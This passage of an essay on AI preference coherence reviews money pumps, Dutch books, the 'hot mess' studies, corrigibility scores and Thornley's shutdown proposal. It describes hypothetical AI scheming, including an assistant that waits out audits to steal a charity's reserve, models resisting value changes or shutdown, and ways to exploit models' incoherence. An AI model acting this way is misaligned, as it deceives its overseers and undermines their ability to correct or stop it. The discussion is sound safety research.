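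The claim that an AI maximises expected utility is informative only if we already know roughly what the AI values, because otherwise it rules nothing out. Ngo's traveller illustrates this, and Bales gives another example. An agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. This agent maximises utility perfectly if we say that it values a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third.

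Avoidance is the premise most directly relevant to cycles. The argument for it is that AI will be under strong pressure from developers, market competition and AI systems themselves to become more competent, and exploitable agents are less competent. Bales replies that organisations under strong competitive pressure remain exploitable. A company board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even if every director has a consistent ranking. Companies still vote this way, presumably because the cycles do them little harm or because voting has other advantages. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, so greater intelligence need not bring greater coherence.

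He then argues that removing an AI's preference cycles would benefit it less than one might think. To exploit the cycles, someone has to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the goods involved. Coherent preferences also wouldn't protect the AI from someone determined to cheat it by lying, making threats or exploiting superior knowledge of the stock market.

Removing cycles also has drawbacks. It takes effort that developers could spend on making the AI better at something else, such as financial reasoning. Maximising expected utility exactly takes an unmanageable amount of computation if the AI describes the world in any detail. And an AI with cyclic preferences might not want a successor without them. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and could train a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would be willing to pay to swap C for A, which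 the original AI would see as paying to make things worse.

The comparison with company boards is weaker than the rest of this case. A board meets a few times a year, and outsiders can rarely make it a series of binding offers. An AI that trades online could receive thousands of offers a day, and anyone with access to the same model could use a questionnaire beforehand to look for cycles in its preferences. Bales himself mentions that access to an AI's source code might make exploitation easier.

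He accepts a weaker version of Avoidance, on which the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards behaving like agents that no one can exploit, especially in situations that they meet often and in which someone has an incentive to exploit them. If so, a model that buys and sells for its users will be under pressure to lose its cyclic preferences among prices and products. Its cycles among jokes, or among pedestrians that a car might hit, could last much longer, because nobody makes money from them.

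## Whether models can be exploited, and what pushes them towards coherence

An opponent could use some of the answers that language models give to make a guaranteed profit. A money pump exploits cyclic preferences. A Dutch book is a set of bets that exploits inconsistent probabilities, so that the model loses money however events turn out. Most of the evidence comes from models' answers to test questions. A model's losses in practice would also depend on who trades with it and on what terms.

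### Sure losses in models' answers

The simplest Dutch book needs only two wordings of the same statement. If a model gives one wording a probability of 60% and the other 50%, a bookmaker can sell it a $1 bet on the first wording for 60 cents, then buy a $1 bet on the second from it for 50 cents. The payouts cancel, so the model loses 10 cents whether or not the statement is true. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) reports that ChatGPT failed to recognise equivalent statements and was therefore open to Dutch books.

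Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, treat both kinds of loss as a safety problem for models that negotiate or do other real-world tasks. They propose a "rationality layer" that samples a model's answers many times and combines them like the votes of a committee. For probabilities, this produces coherent numbers. For preferences, the layer takes the majority choice in each pair and repeatedly divides the options into two groups, roughly so that as many majority choices as possible favour one group over the other. The resulting preferences contain no cycles. But such a layer can only remove a cycle among options it considers together, and a trader can offer one swap at a time without revealing the rest.

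The MIT economist Isaiah Andrews proposes a more general way to look for such losses in *Revealed Rationality*. It relies on representation theorems, which prove that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective can account for it. Because these theorems work in both directions, a model that passes a test built on one of them has passed every possible test of that kind of rationality on the same answers. The tester invents choice problems, collects the model's answers and computes a penalty, which is zero if the answers are coherent. No one has to know the right answers. Andrews describes three such tests:

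- For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model, per dollar of total stake.
- For purchases, it measures how badly a model's choices at different prices contradict each other.
- For investments with uncertain returns, it measures how far the choices are from ones that a single set of beliefs and a single utility function could explain.

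*Revealed Rationality* contains proofs but no experiments. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran the first test, using 15 models, in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They showed each model 60 days of returns for a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They asked 14 such questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, using a separate session for every question, as if it came from a different user.

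In one case, GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, gave a probability of 40.00% to a small fall in a stock's price, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. A bettor could buy a ticket from the model on each of the first two events for 78.33 cents in total, and sell it a ticket on the third for 81.67 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if its event happens. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per dollar of stake across the three $1 tickets.

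This was an unusually bad case for GPT-OSS-120B, which averaged 0.2 cents per dollar. Mistral Small 3.2 had the worst average of the 15 models, at 20 cents. Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs helped only modestly. When the person asking added an irrelevant remark, such as that they felt optimistic or that their gut said 70%, the guaranteed profit rose by as much as a factor of ten.

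Andrews and Sarkar point out that these profits are hypothetical, because nobody could trade at the models' stated probabilities. The profits also concern beliefs rather than preferences, so they do not show how much a trader could make from a preference cycle.

### Choices at changing prices

The second test in *Revealed Rationality* comes closer to testing for preference cycles. Suppose a model spends $10 a week on bread and milk. In the first week bread costs $1 and milk $2, and the model buys two loaves and four pints. In the second week the prices swap, and it buys four loaves and two pints. In each week it could have bought the other week's basket for $8. Its choices therefore rank each basket above the other, which is a preference cycle of length two.

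Economists measure such contradictions with the critical cost efficiency index. They count a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost less than some fraction of what the buyer spent, and lower that fraction until the contradiction disappears. The index is the resulting fraction, which is 0.8 here and 1 for a perfectly consistent buyer. Another measure is how much money a trader could extract from the model. If the prices kept alternating, the trader could buy each basket when it cost $8 and sell it to the model the following week for $10.

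Even an old model did well by this standard. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others, and found average scores above 0.997, better than people's in comparable experiments. But those tests involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and richer choices could reveal more contradictions. Wen found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert, for example, made its choices substantially less consistent. Andrews suggests testing consistency within one role at a time, since people in different roles may reasonably choose differently, but a trader trying to exploit a model would have no reason to keep it in one role.

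### Reasoning and the four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

- Completeness: they asked about each pair in both orders. A model failed if it called the options incomparable or if its answer depended on the order.
- Transitivity: they asked about all three pairs in a triple and checked that the answers were consistent. In one triple the options were a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death and a silence that leads to a death.
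- Continuity: they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of the $30 in steps of five percentage points. The model's choice should switch only once.
- Independence: they mixed two options with the same third one and checked that the model's preference stayed the same.

Models that reasoned before answering met requirements of rationality more often than those that didn't, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even the basic requirements, and that they should not be used in economic settings that assume stable preferences.

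The tests support a narrower conclusion. For continuity and independence, the prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so success may show only that reasoning helps a model follow an instruction and do arithmetic. The completeness test doesn't distinguish a preferential gap from a habit of choosing by position. A model could also pass the transitivity test by answering "Indifferent" every time, because the questions allowed that answer.

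A model's written reasoning also does not always determine its choice. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3 8B $20 or $30, it wrote that it could not receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

Other studies suggest that reasoning improves coherence only to a limited extent. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Paleka and colleagues found that even models that reasoned at length made substantially inconsistent forecasts. *LLM Rationality* reports diminishing returns from longer reasoning, although it measures the quality of a model's answers, not whether its choices satisfy the axioms.

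### What a trader would need

To exploit a cycle, a trader first has to find it, which may only take some private questioning of the same model.

A trader might be able to exploit a model whose preferences contain no cycle, if its answers are noisy. Suppose a model consistently ranks a bicycle above an armchair but chooses the armchair 30% of the time. If the trader can repeat a refused offer and each answer is independent of the last, the model will trade its bicycle for the armchair after 3.3 offers on average. It will then pay a small fee to get the bicycle back after another 1.4, so the trader collects a fee about once every five offers. Setting the temperature to 0 would stop this, as long as the trader repeats the same offer in the same words.

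A trader who writes the offers can also exploit framing effects. With reasoning on, Qwen3 4B chose between a gamble and a sure sum almost exactly by the average payout. But when Tak and colleagues prompted it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble's average payout was 15% higher than the sure sum. If it made the same choices when trading, someone could sell it a gamble with an average payout of $11.50 for about $11, prompt it to act afraid, and buy the gamble back for $10. A model can satisfy all four axioms under each prompt and still lose money to someone who changes the prompt between trades.

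Foresight protects an agent less in practice than in philosophical arguments. It blocks the simple money pump, as Gustafsson accepts, but only if the agent knows which offers are coming. A real trader can keep the next offer secret, and the simple pump may then be enough to exploit the agent.

Whether a model can see its earlier answers matters more. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities in one question instead of in separate sessions, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding alone would produce. A model that can see its earlier trades might likewise avoid completing a cycle. But an agent that starts a new session for every purchase would need a record of its past trades and a reason to check it.

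Limits on prices and spending restrict how much a model can lose. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests whether language model agents can update probabilities correctly, notes that a trader can make the loss from a Dutch book arbitrarily large by multiplying every stake by the same number. But in the simple money pump, the fee for each swap can't exceed what the swap is worth to the model, so a trader who wants more has to repeat the cycle of swaps. In either case, an agent that can spend only $50 a day without a person's approval can lose at most $50 a day without that approval.

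A model can also protect itself from a Dutch book by building a margin into each price. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked equals the largest gap on any single event between the model's stated probabilities and the nearest coherent set. A model that moved every price in its own favour by this amount would therefore be safe. The margin would average 0.2 cents on a $1 ticket for GPT-OSS-120B, but 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, which few bettors would accept.

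### Noticing the loss

One objection is that any capable agent would notice after one round that it had paid for what it already had, and would refuse to go on. This is a good objection when a single trader keeps returning to the same agent, because even a simple program could compare the agent's possessions and money with what it had a day earlier.

The objection is weaker if many traders each take a little money. One shop swaps the agent's bicycle for a coffee machine, another swaps the coffee machine for an armchair, and a third swaps the armchair for a bicycle. Each charges 20 cents for an exchange the agent wants. No shop has cheated anyone or needs to know about the cycle. The agent has a bicycle again and has lost 60 cents, although no single trade looks like a mistake.

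A trader can also exploit many copies of the same model once each. If 100,000 people use agents with the same preference cycle, a trader who takes 60 cents from each agent by leading it around the cycle once makes $60,000. Each agent may learn from its loss, but this won't protect the others unless the company that runs the agents compares their records.

Competition would reduce these profits. If several shops offer the same swap, the agent can go to the cheapest, and the fee will fall towards what the exchange costs the shop. The agent may still trade in a cycle, but its fees will mostly cover real costs such as delivery. The agent will only lose a lot if a trader has little competition or knows about a cycle that others have missed.

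### Where pressure towards coherence could come from

Some writers on AI safety argue that losses like these push agents towards coherence, whether or not incoherence is irrational. On this view an incoherent agent will tend to become more coherent, though it may never become fully so, and other pressures may be stronger. The push could come from three directions:

- The agent may notice that it is wasting resources and reform its own preferences.
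- Developers may correct incoherent systems, or choose more coherent ones to build on.
- Agents that waste resources may lose out to agents that don't.

The best evidence of pressure towards coherence concerns developers and comes from forecasting. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model to forecast accurately and found that its forecasts also became more consistent, although they had not trained it for consistency. Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Developers who want accurate forecasts may therefore get some coherence without training for it.

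Pressure for accuracy may push models only weakly towards coherence, however. The models' guaranteed losses differed by a factor of about 100, while their accuracy scores differed by only about 10%. The researchers could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by their coherence, but only 32 by their accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily choose a much less coherent model.

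Preferences have no accuracy score, so this pressure may not affect them at all. Bini, Cong and colleagues found that large, advanced models often answered rationally in tasks about beliefs. In tasks about preferences, they found that answers became more like people's as models became larger or more advanced. People's preferences show framing effects and some cycles, so greater ability won't necessarily remove these from models. However, asking the models to decide rationally reduced their biases.

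The pressure towards coherence also depends on who bears the loss. If an agent loses 60 cents of its user's money, the user may never find out, and the developer has little reason to act. Spreading losses over many traders or users therefore makes them easier to inflict and reduces the pressure to prevent them. The pressure is likely to be greatest where one firm, such as a trading company, runs an agent with its own money and checks the accounts.

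### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to change?

A further problem with self-reform is that it is unclear why an agent with cyclic preferences should want to become more coherent rather than less. For example, the academic who traded three contracts in a circle ended up with the original one, having lost $20. The trades seem to have been a mistake, because the academic prefers the original contract without the loss. But the academic also preferred the result of each trade to what came before it, so by the same preferences the $20 paid for three improvements.

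We can call the outcome a loss only if we give the direct comparison between the first and last contracts more weight than the three comparisons in between. An outsider with coherent preferences would readily do so, but the academic's own preferences don't require it. An agent that judges only the next swap could see that it had gone in a circle and still find no reason to refuse that swap.

The same difficulty arises in choosing a repair. Giving up any one of the academic's three preferences leaves a ranking, but each of the three possible rankings puts a different contract first and leads to some choices that go against the preference given up. A change that added another cycle would likewise be good by some of the academic's preferences and bad by others.

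An agent that loses $20 because of three intransitive preferences might revise them so that it can keep as many of its other preferences as possible. If nearly everything else it wants costs money, it has many reasons to avoid the loss and only three preferences that led to it. Alternatively, it may dislike being exploited. Both explanations are plausible for people, but they assume a preference about one's own preferences, which a machine might not have unless training had produced it.

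This problem affects only self-reform. A developer who is losing money can retrain a model regardless of what the model prefers, and an agent that has spent its whole budget has to stop trading even if it preferred every swap it made.

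## The argument that some incoherence is safer

A developer who can retrain a model to remove its preference cycles still has to decide whether to do so. Some writers on AI safety think inconsistency gives people some protection. Nobody yet knows how to make sure an AI has the goals its developers intended, and an AI with a wrong goal may do less harm if it pursues it inconsistently.

### Pursuing a wrong goal fitfully

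In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) explains why coherence could make a wrong goal dangerous. An agent that maximises a utility function has a reason to control anything that could help it, which for many goals means almost everything. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be satisfied with red cubes, but they would still compete for the energy to make them. An agent that doesn't maximise anything can tend to bring about a result without taking every opportunity to do so.

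Grace calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents". Her example is a program made of a huge number of simple reflexes, such as moving north when in the hallway, that together tidy a house. Nothing in the program searches for better ways to keep the house tidy, so it won't find strategies such as locking the residents out. Grace thinks buyers may well prefer systems like this, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

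This example is a better argument for limited systems than for inconsistent ones. The tidying program always does the same thing in the same situation, and it need not have any preference cycles. It is safe because it doesn't search for new plans. A model with cyclic preferences could still search hard for ways to get whatever it prefers at the moment.

Inconsistency also makes a system harder to trust. Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can trust an autonomous agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent. If each choice looks reasonable but the choices don't fit together, passing a safety test is weak evidence of what the agent will do in situations the test didn't cover. They think coherence is probably necessary for an AI to act safely in circumstances unlike its training. Grace's employers similarly value rule-following staff because they can predict what those staff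 will do.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, doubts that very intelligent AI would pursue a single goal. He points out that people, the most intelligent animals, are "a hot mess" of changing and self-defeating aims. He hypothesizes that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. If so, failures of advanced AI should look more like industrial accidents than like a takeover.

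To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five ranked the entries by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, which he described as how well a single fixed utility function explains the thing's behaviour. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models, those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent.

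Sohl-Dickstein presents this as a pilot study. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may not have been judging the same thing. Replies in an online discussion of his essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggest two other explanations for the pattern:

- The raters may have taken simple behaviour for coherent behaviour. An oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water will not pull the lever when it is dry, so it is not pursuing its goal very well. But its behaviour is easy to describe, which makes it seem coherent.
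- An organisation usually needs either intelligence or coherence to become well known. In a list of well-known organisations, those that lack one quality will therefore tend to have the other, even if the two are unrelated among organisations in general.

Even if the hypothesis is right, systems could become more dangerous as they become more intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share that it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies half of it has an effective capability of 50, while one with a capability of 1,000 that applies only a fifth has 200. One reply adds that developers select for effective capability, because a system that can't keep to a task will lose out in the market to one that can.

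Sohl-Dickstein also argues that incoherence is at least easy to notice, because an incoherent model will misbehave at every stage of development. A coherent model with a slightly wrong goal may cooperate until that goal conflicts with people's interests. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* questions how much this helps, because a clever and coherent system could pretend to be incoherent.

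### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a related idea on language models. The researchers, who included Sohl-Dickstein, split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. They then defined

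error-incoherence = variance / error.

Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose answers scatter around the right answer.

Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Their tasks included exam questions, software repairs and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected, and they generally took at least 30 samples per question.

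The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models reason longer about hard questions. But even among answers to the same question, the longer half had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, though it was about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 models, which went up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy exam questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, but this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

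Hägele and colleagues conclude from these results that when advanced AI fails at long and difficult tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown, and they don't regard such accidents as safe.

The trouble with error-incoherence as a guide to danger is that it is a ratio. The table compares two models, with invented numbers.

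| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 20% |
| Stronger model | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 80% |

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the stronger model has four times the error-incoherence even though its answers scatter much less than the weaker model's. It adds that in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. A member of the research team replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, since the team had measured only whether a model's errors are consistent from one sample to the next. The team member also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligent AI.

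Error-incoherence is also different from cyclic preferences. A model that always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A has cyclic preferences, but its answers don't vary. The study is therefore evidence about noise, and we can't use it to predict whether larger models will have fewer cycles.

Reducing the noise in a model's answers doesn't remove a wrong goal. For each of a set of science questions, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. If a model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, averaging eight answers lowers the variance to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.03. The squared bias is then two thirds of the total error. If the bias comes from a wrong goal, the averaged model will pursue that goal more reliably.

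The researchers also point out that bias has two sources. A model may depart from its training objective, or that objective may differ from what its developers wanted. The second source hardly mattered in their tasks, which had clear right answers. Where it does matter, they worry that it will become the main source of error, because variance and the first kind of bias should both shrink as models improve. The study therefore gives little reassurance about a capable model that learned the wrong objective.

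### Whose ranking a repair would keep

Removing a cycle means giving up at least one of the preferences in it, and reasonable people may disagree about which one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people's values are coherent only locally. Someone deciding whether to emigrate may have no settled view of how much political freedom is worth in material security, but a utility function over all outcomes has to set an exchange rate between the two. The paper concludes that developers should not aim for AI that maximises one utility function across every domain.

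Disagreement among people is a good reason not to impose a ranking on a model, but a weak reason to keep a cycle. Some models seem to combine several rankings of which pedestrians a car should spare. Training such a model to use one ranking would give every user the same contested answer. But if the cycle is left in place, someone who asks about an athlete and an executive still gets a firm answer, as does someone who asks about the executive and an old woman. Neither learns that the model's answers conflict, or that people disagree about such cases. Answers that mention the disagreement, or that show no preference between the options, would reflect it better.

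If a developer has to choose a ranking, it can make the choice less arbitrary. Mazeika and colleagues propose matching a model's utilities to those of a citizen assembly, a representative group of people selected by lot to deliberate on a contested issue. The choice would then be easier to defend to people who disagree with it. But the assembly might not produce a ranking, because its majority votes can form a cycle.

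### Whether settled values resist correction

An agent with settled goals may also try to keep them. If its goal is changed, it will probably stop working towards the old one, so the change is usually bad by the standards of the old goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses the idea that this would give agents with very different final goals an incentive to preserve them. An AI without settled values would have less to protect and might be easier to correct.

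Mazeika and colleagues tested how models feel about such changes by treating a change of values as one more outcome for the model to rank. Their method has four steps:

1. Take two outcomes, o₁ and o₂, and note which one the model prefers.
2. Describe a future in which the model's preference between them has reversed.
3. Calculate how severe the reversal is, which is the difference in fitted utility between the outcomes: Δ = |U(o₁) − U(o₂)|.
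4. Fit the utilities again with the reversals included, and correlate each reversal's severity with the model's utility for it.

This correlation is called the "corrigibility score" because researchers call an AI that accepts correction "corrigible". Suppose a model gives a kayak a utility of 0.5 and an asteroid strike −3. Coming to prefer the asteroid strike would be a reversal with a severity of 3.5. Reversing a preference between two nearly equal sums of money might have a severity of 0.1. A model that ranks severe reversals far below mild ones has a low score.

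The score fell as models' MMLU scores rose, so more capable models were less favourable to large changes in their values. Mazeika and colleagues add that the results do not show that current models actively resist such changes. They asked models to compare descriptions of possible futures, and did not observe how models responded to attempts to retrain them.

The decline may not reflect a growing attachment to existing values. The fitted utilities of weak models are noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Even if every model disliked severe reversals equally, strong models would score lower because their dislike would be easier to measure. The reversals are also arbitrary, since the researchers sampled the pairs of outcomes. A developer would want a model to object to a future in which it prefers an asteroid strike to a kayak. A better test would use corrections that a developer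 might want to make, and measure whether the model accepts them even when it disagrees.

The result also doesn't isolate the effect of coherence. Capable models had more orderly preferences and lower corrigibility scores, but the orderly preferences may not have caused the lower scores. A model with coherent preferences can rank accepting correction above all its other aims. And an agent with cyclic preferences can object to a repair, as Bales pointed out in the case of an AI that trains its own successor.

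Some models may resist change for reasons other than having coherent preferences. In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Anna Salamon notes that language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights. She asks whether almost any sufficiently intelligent mind would do this, or whether the models are imitating what people have written about dangerous AI. If they are imitating, making their preferences less coherent may not help, since a model can imitate a scheming AI without having a utility function.

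### Becoming coherent later

A model with incoherent preferences may become more coherent over time. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an AI could come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. He compares this to utilitarians replacing many moral intuitions with a single concern for welfare.

In Ngo's account, incoherence is a safeguard that may not last. He expects early advanced AI to have a mixture of values, such as obedience, honesty, curiosity and a wish for more tools, and seizing power would conflict with many of them. But an AI that values curiosity, tools and stockpiling resources might come to see all three as parts of gaining power over the world, and could then pursue power at the expense of obedience and honesty. Other mixtures could turn into something better, such as benevolence towards other agents. Ngo thinks these changes would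 be hard to predict or detect, and might happen only when the AI meets a new kind of situation, perhaps after its release.

If he is right, leaving a model's values unsettled only postpones the choice of a ranking, and the ranking may then come from a process that nobody controls. Developers who settle the values early can at least test the result.

But incoherent values may also stay incoherent. Ngo himself expects early advanced AI to be more reluctant than people to change its values, and he notes that people rarely feel any need to systematise their taste in food. Grace shows that an attempt at repair can also fail. In her example an agent likes bananas and oranges equally, and its preferences run in a circle:

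apples ≻ bananas ~ oranges ≻ pears ≻ apples.

The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are now

apples ≻ bananas ~ oranges ~ pears ≻ apples,

which is still a circle. Grace thinks such failures are probably less common than successful repairs, but says she doesn't know.

Sohl-Dickstein suggests watching whether intelligence and coherence start to increase together. If they do, he says, people should worry more about systems that consistently pursue a wrong goal. The two already increase together by the measures that Mazeika and colleagues used, but not on the ladders that Ajayi and colleagues built. Whether this warning sign has appeared therefore depends on which test one trusts.

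### Three assistants with the same bad goal

Three hypothetical assistants each pay a charity's suppliers, handling 100 bills of $1,000 a month. Because of a fault in training, each would rather move money into an account it controls than pay a supplier. An auditor checks five randomly chosen payments a month. The first assistant has coherent preferences, the second has preferences that form a cycle, and the third makes choices that depend on wording.

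The coherent assistant prefers a large sum later to a small one now, and it works out that it would soon lose the job if it stole from suppliers. It pays every bill for two years. The charity is pleased and gives it access to a $2 million reserve, and the assistant takes all of it. The audits could not have given any warning, because the assistant had stolen nothing until then.

The assistant that depends on wording steals whenever a supplier's document is headed "transfer request" and pays whenever it is headed "invoice". If it receives ten transfer requests a month, it steals $10,000 in that time. A random check of five payments has a 42% chance of including at least one of the ten, so the auditor catches the assistant after 2.4 months on average, when it has taken about $24,000. This is much better for the charity than losing $2 million. However, anyone who discovered the pattern and wanted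 to hurt the charity could send hundreds of transfer requests in a day. A developer who had tested the assistant only with invoices would have found nothing wrong.

The harm the cyclic assistant does depends on which options are in its cycle. Suppose it can hide the charity's money in three banks, and prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, but prefers any of them to paying the supplier. It will steal as readily as the coherent assistant, and may waste some of the money on transfer fees. It could also wait for the reserve, since the cycle doesn't prevent that.

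A cycle helps the charity only if it includes paying the supplier. Suppose the assistant prefers stealing from the first bank to paying the supplier, paying the supplier to stealing from the second bank, and stealing from the second bank to stealing from the first. It steals if only the first bank is available, and pays if only the second is. The charity could stop the thefts by blocking the first bank, but it would have to know about the cycle.

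In this example, the charity loses less to the assistant whose choices depend on wording because that assistant doesn't wait for a better opportunity. A limit on how much any assistant can transfer without a person's approval would protect the charity from all three assistants.

Incoherence would also make an assistant with a good goal less useful. Let q be the probability that training produces a bad goal, H the harm a coherent assistant would do with that goal, and G the good it would do with the right one. If incoherence cuts both the harm and the good in half, it is worth having only if

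qH > (1 − q)G.

If the chance of a bad goal is 1%, the argument for incoherence holds only when the possible harm is more than 99 times the possible good. That could be true of a system powerful enough to take over a country, but it is unlikely for one that can spend only $100,000 a month. The argument is therefore strongest for very powerful systems, but the calculation leaves out accidents, which would also be worst with those systems.

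### What keeps human incoherence in check

Most people do little harm, even though people have preference cycles and show framing effects. This may be because most people have little power and others can stop them, so it is limited evidence that incoherence is fairly benign.

In reply to Sohl-Dickstein, the writer Gwern argues that by the survey's logic an amoeba is more coherent than a person, yet people kill amoebas all the time by pouring bleach down the drain, usually without noticing. Greater coherence doesn't protect the weaker party, and the stronger one can do damage without a consistent plan. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* gives the example of granting almost unlimited power to a random person or to the US Congress, which the survey ranked among the least coherent organisations. Either could pursue more power and resources effectively enough to be dangerous. Lauro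 Langosco, another critic, proposes asking how much a system influences its environment instead of how coherent it is. One participant in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that AI could take control while being no more coherent than people.

In these comparisons, the stronger party does more harm even though it is no more coherent. This doesn't rule out some benefit from incoherence. Gwern allows that an incoherent agent might do less harm than its power would suggest, but points out that nobody has shown how much less. Existing estimates of an agent's power may also already account for its incoherence.

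People are also inconsistent in different ways, which makes their inconsistencies easier to contain. When a charity requires two signatures on a payment, a misleading document that fools one employee may not fool the other. Copies of the same model don't offer this protection. If a second copy of the assistant had to approve each payment, a document headed "transfer request" would probably sway both copies.

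## Missing preferences as an alternative to cycles

A preference cycle protects people only if it happens to involve the right options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes deliberately departing from coherence by training an agent to have no preference about how long it runs before someone shuts it down. Its preferences would be incomplete but contain no cycles, and it could still prefer doing its work well to doing it badly.

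### Telling a gap from a tie

Slightly improving one of two options can distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. An indifferent agent considers each option at least as good as the other, so it will always prefer the improved one. An agent with a preferential gap considers neither option at least as good as the other, so it may still have no preference after the improvement, as in the choice between law and music.

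Thornley gives the example of someone buying ice cream. The person picks at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always takes the chips when choosing between the two kinds of mint. If the person had been indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, the chips would have tipped the choice. No utility function U can represent these preferences, because it would need

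U(pistachio) = U(mint), U(pistachio) = U(mint with chips), and U(mint with chips) > U(mint).

A gap can also be limited. If the shop put raisins in the mint, the person might start to prefer pistachio. Thornley wants the agent's gap to be unlimited, so that no change in the quality of its work would give it a preference between running for a short time and running for a long time.

Thornley defines preference more strictly than the majority rule does. Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers x to y only if it would always choose x, and it lacks a preference if it would choose at random. A model that picks x over y 60% of the time prefers x by majority rule but has no preference by Thornley's definition.

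### Why an agent would care about shutdown

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the problem this proposal is meant to solve. Developers want an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems suggest that this is hard. Roughly, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed, and more patient agents will sacrifice more now to influence the button later.

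Suppose an agent is drafting a speech that will receive a score from 0 to 10. It has a 60% chance of shutting down early, with a draft worth 4 points, and a 40% chance of shutting down late, with a draft worth 9. It can spend time changing the odds to 30% and 70%, but this lowers the score by one point in either case.

- Leaving the odds alone: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0 points
- Changing the odds: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5 points

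An agent that maximises its expected score will therefore give up something to make early shutdown less likely. It would have no reason to change the odds if the early and late drafts were worth exactly the same, but with complete preferences, any small improvement to one of them would make the agent prefer that draft.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that these theorems show as much as they seem to. They assume, among other things, that the agent cares only about what happens after any tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself, but a developer could try to train an agent to dislike tampering. Thornley answers that this is a good first defence but complicated to teach, because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by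 satisfying its user is not. Having no preference about how long it runs is a simpler condition, and a developer can easily check how long an agent ran.

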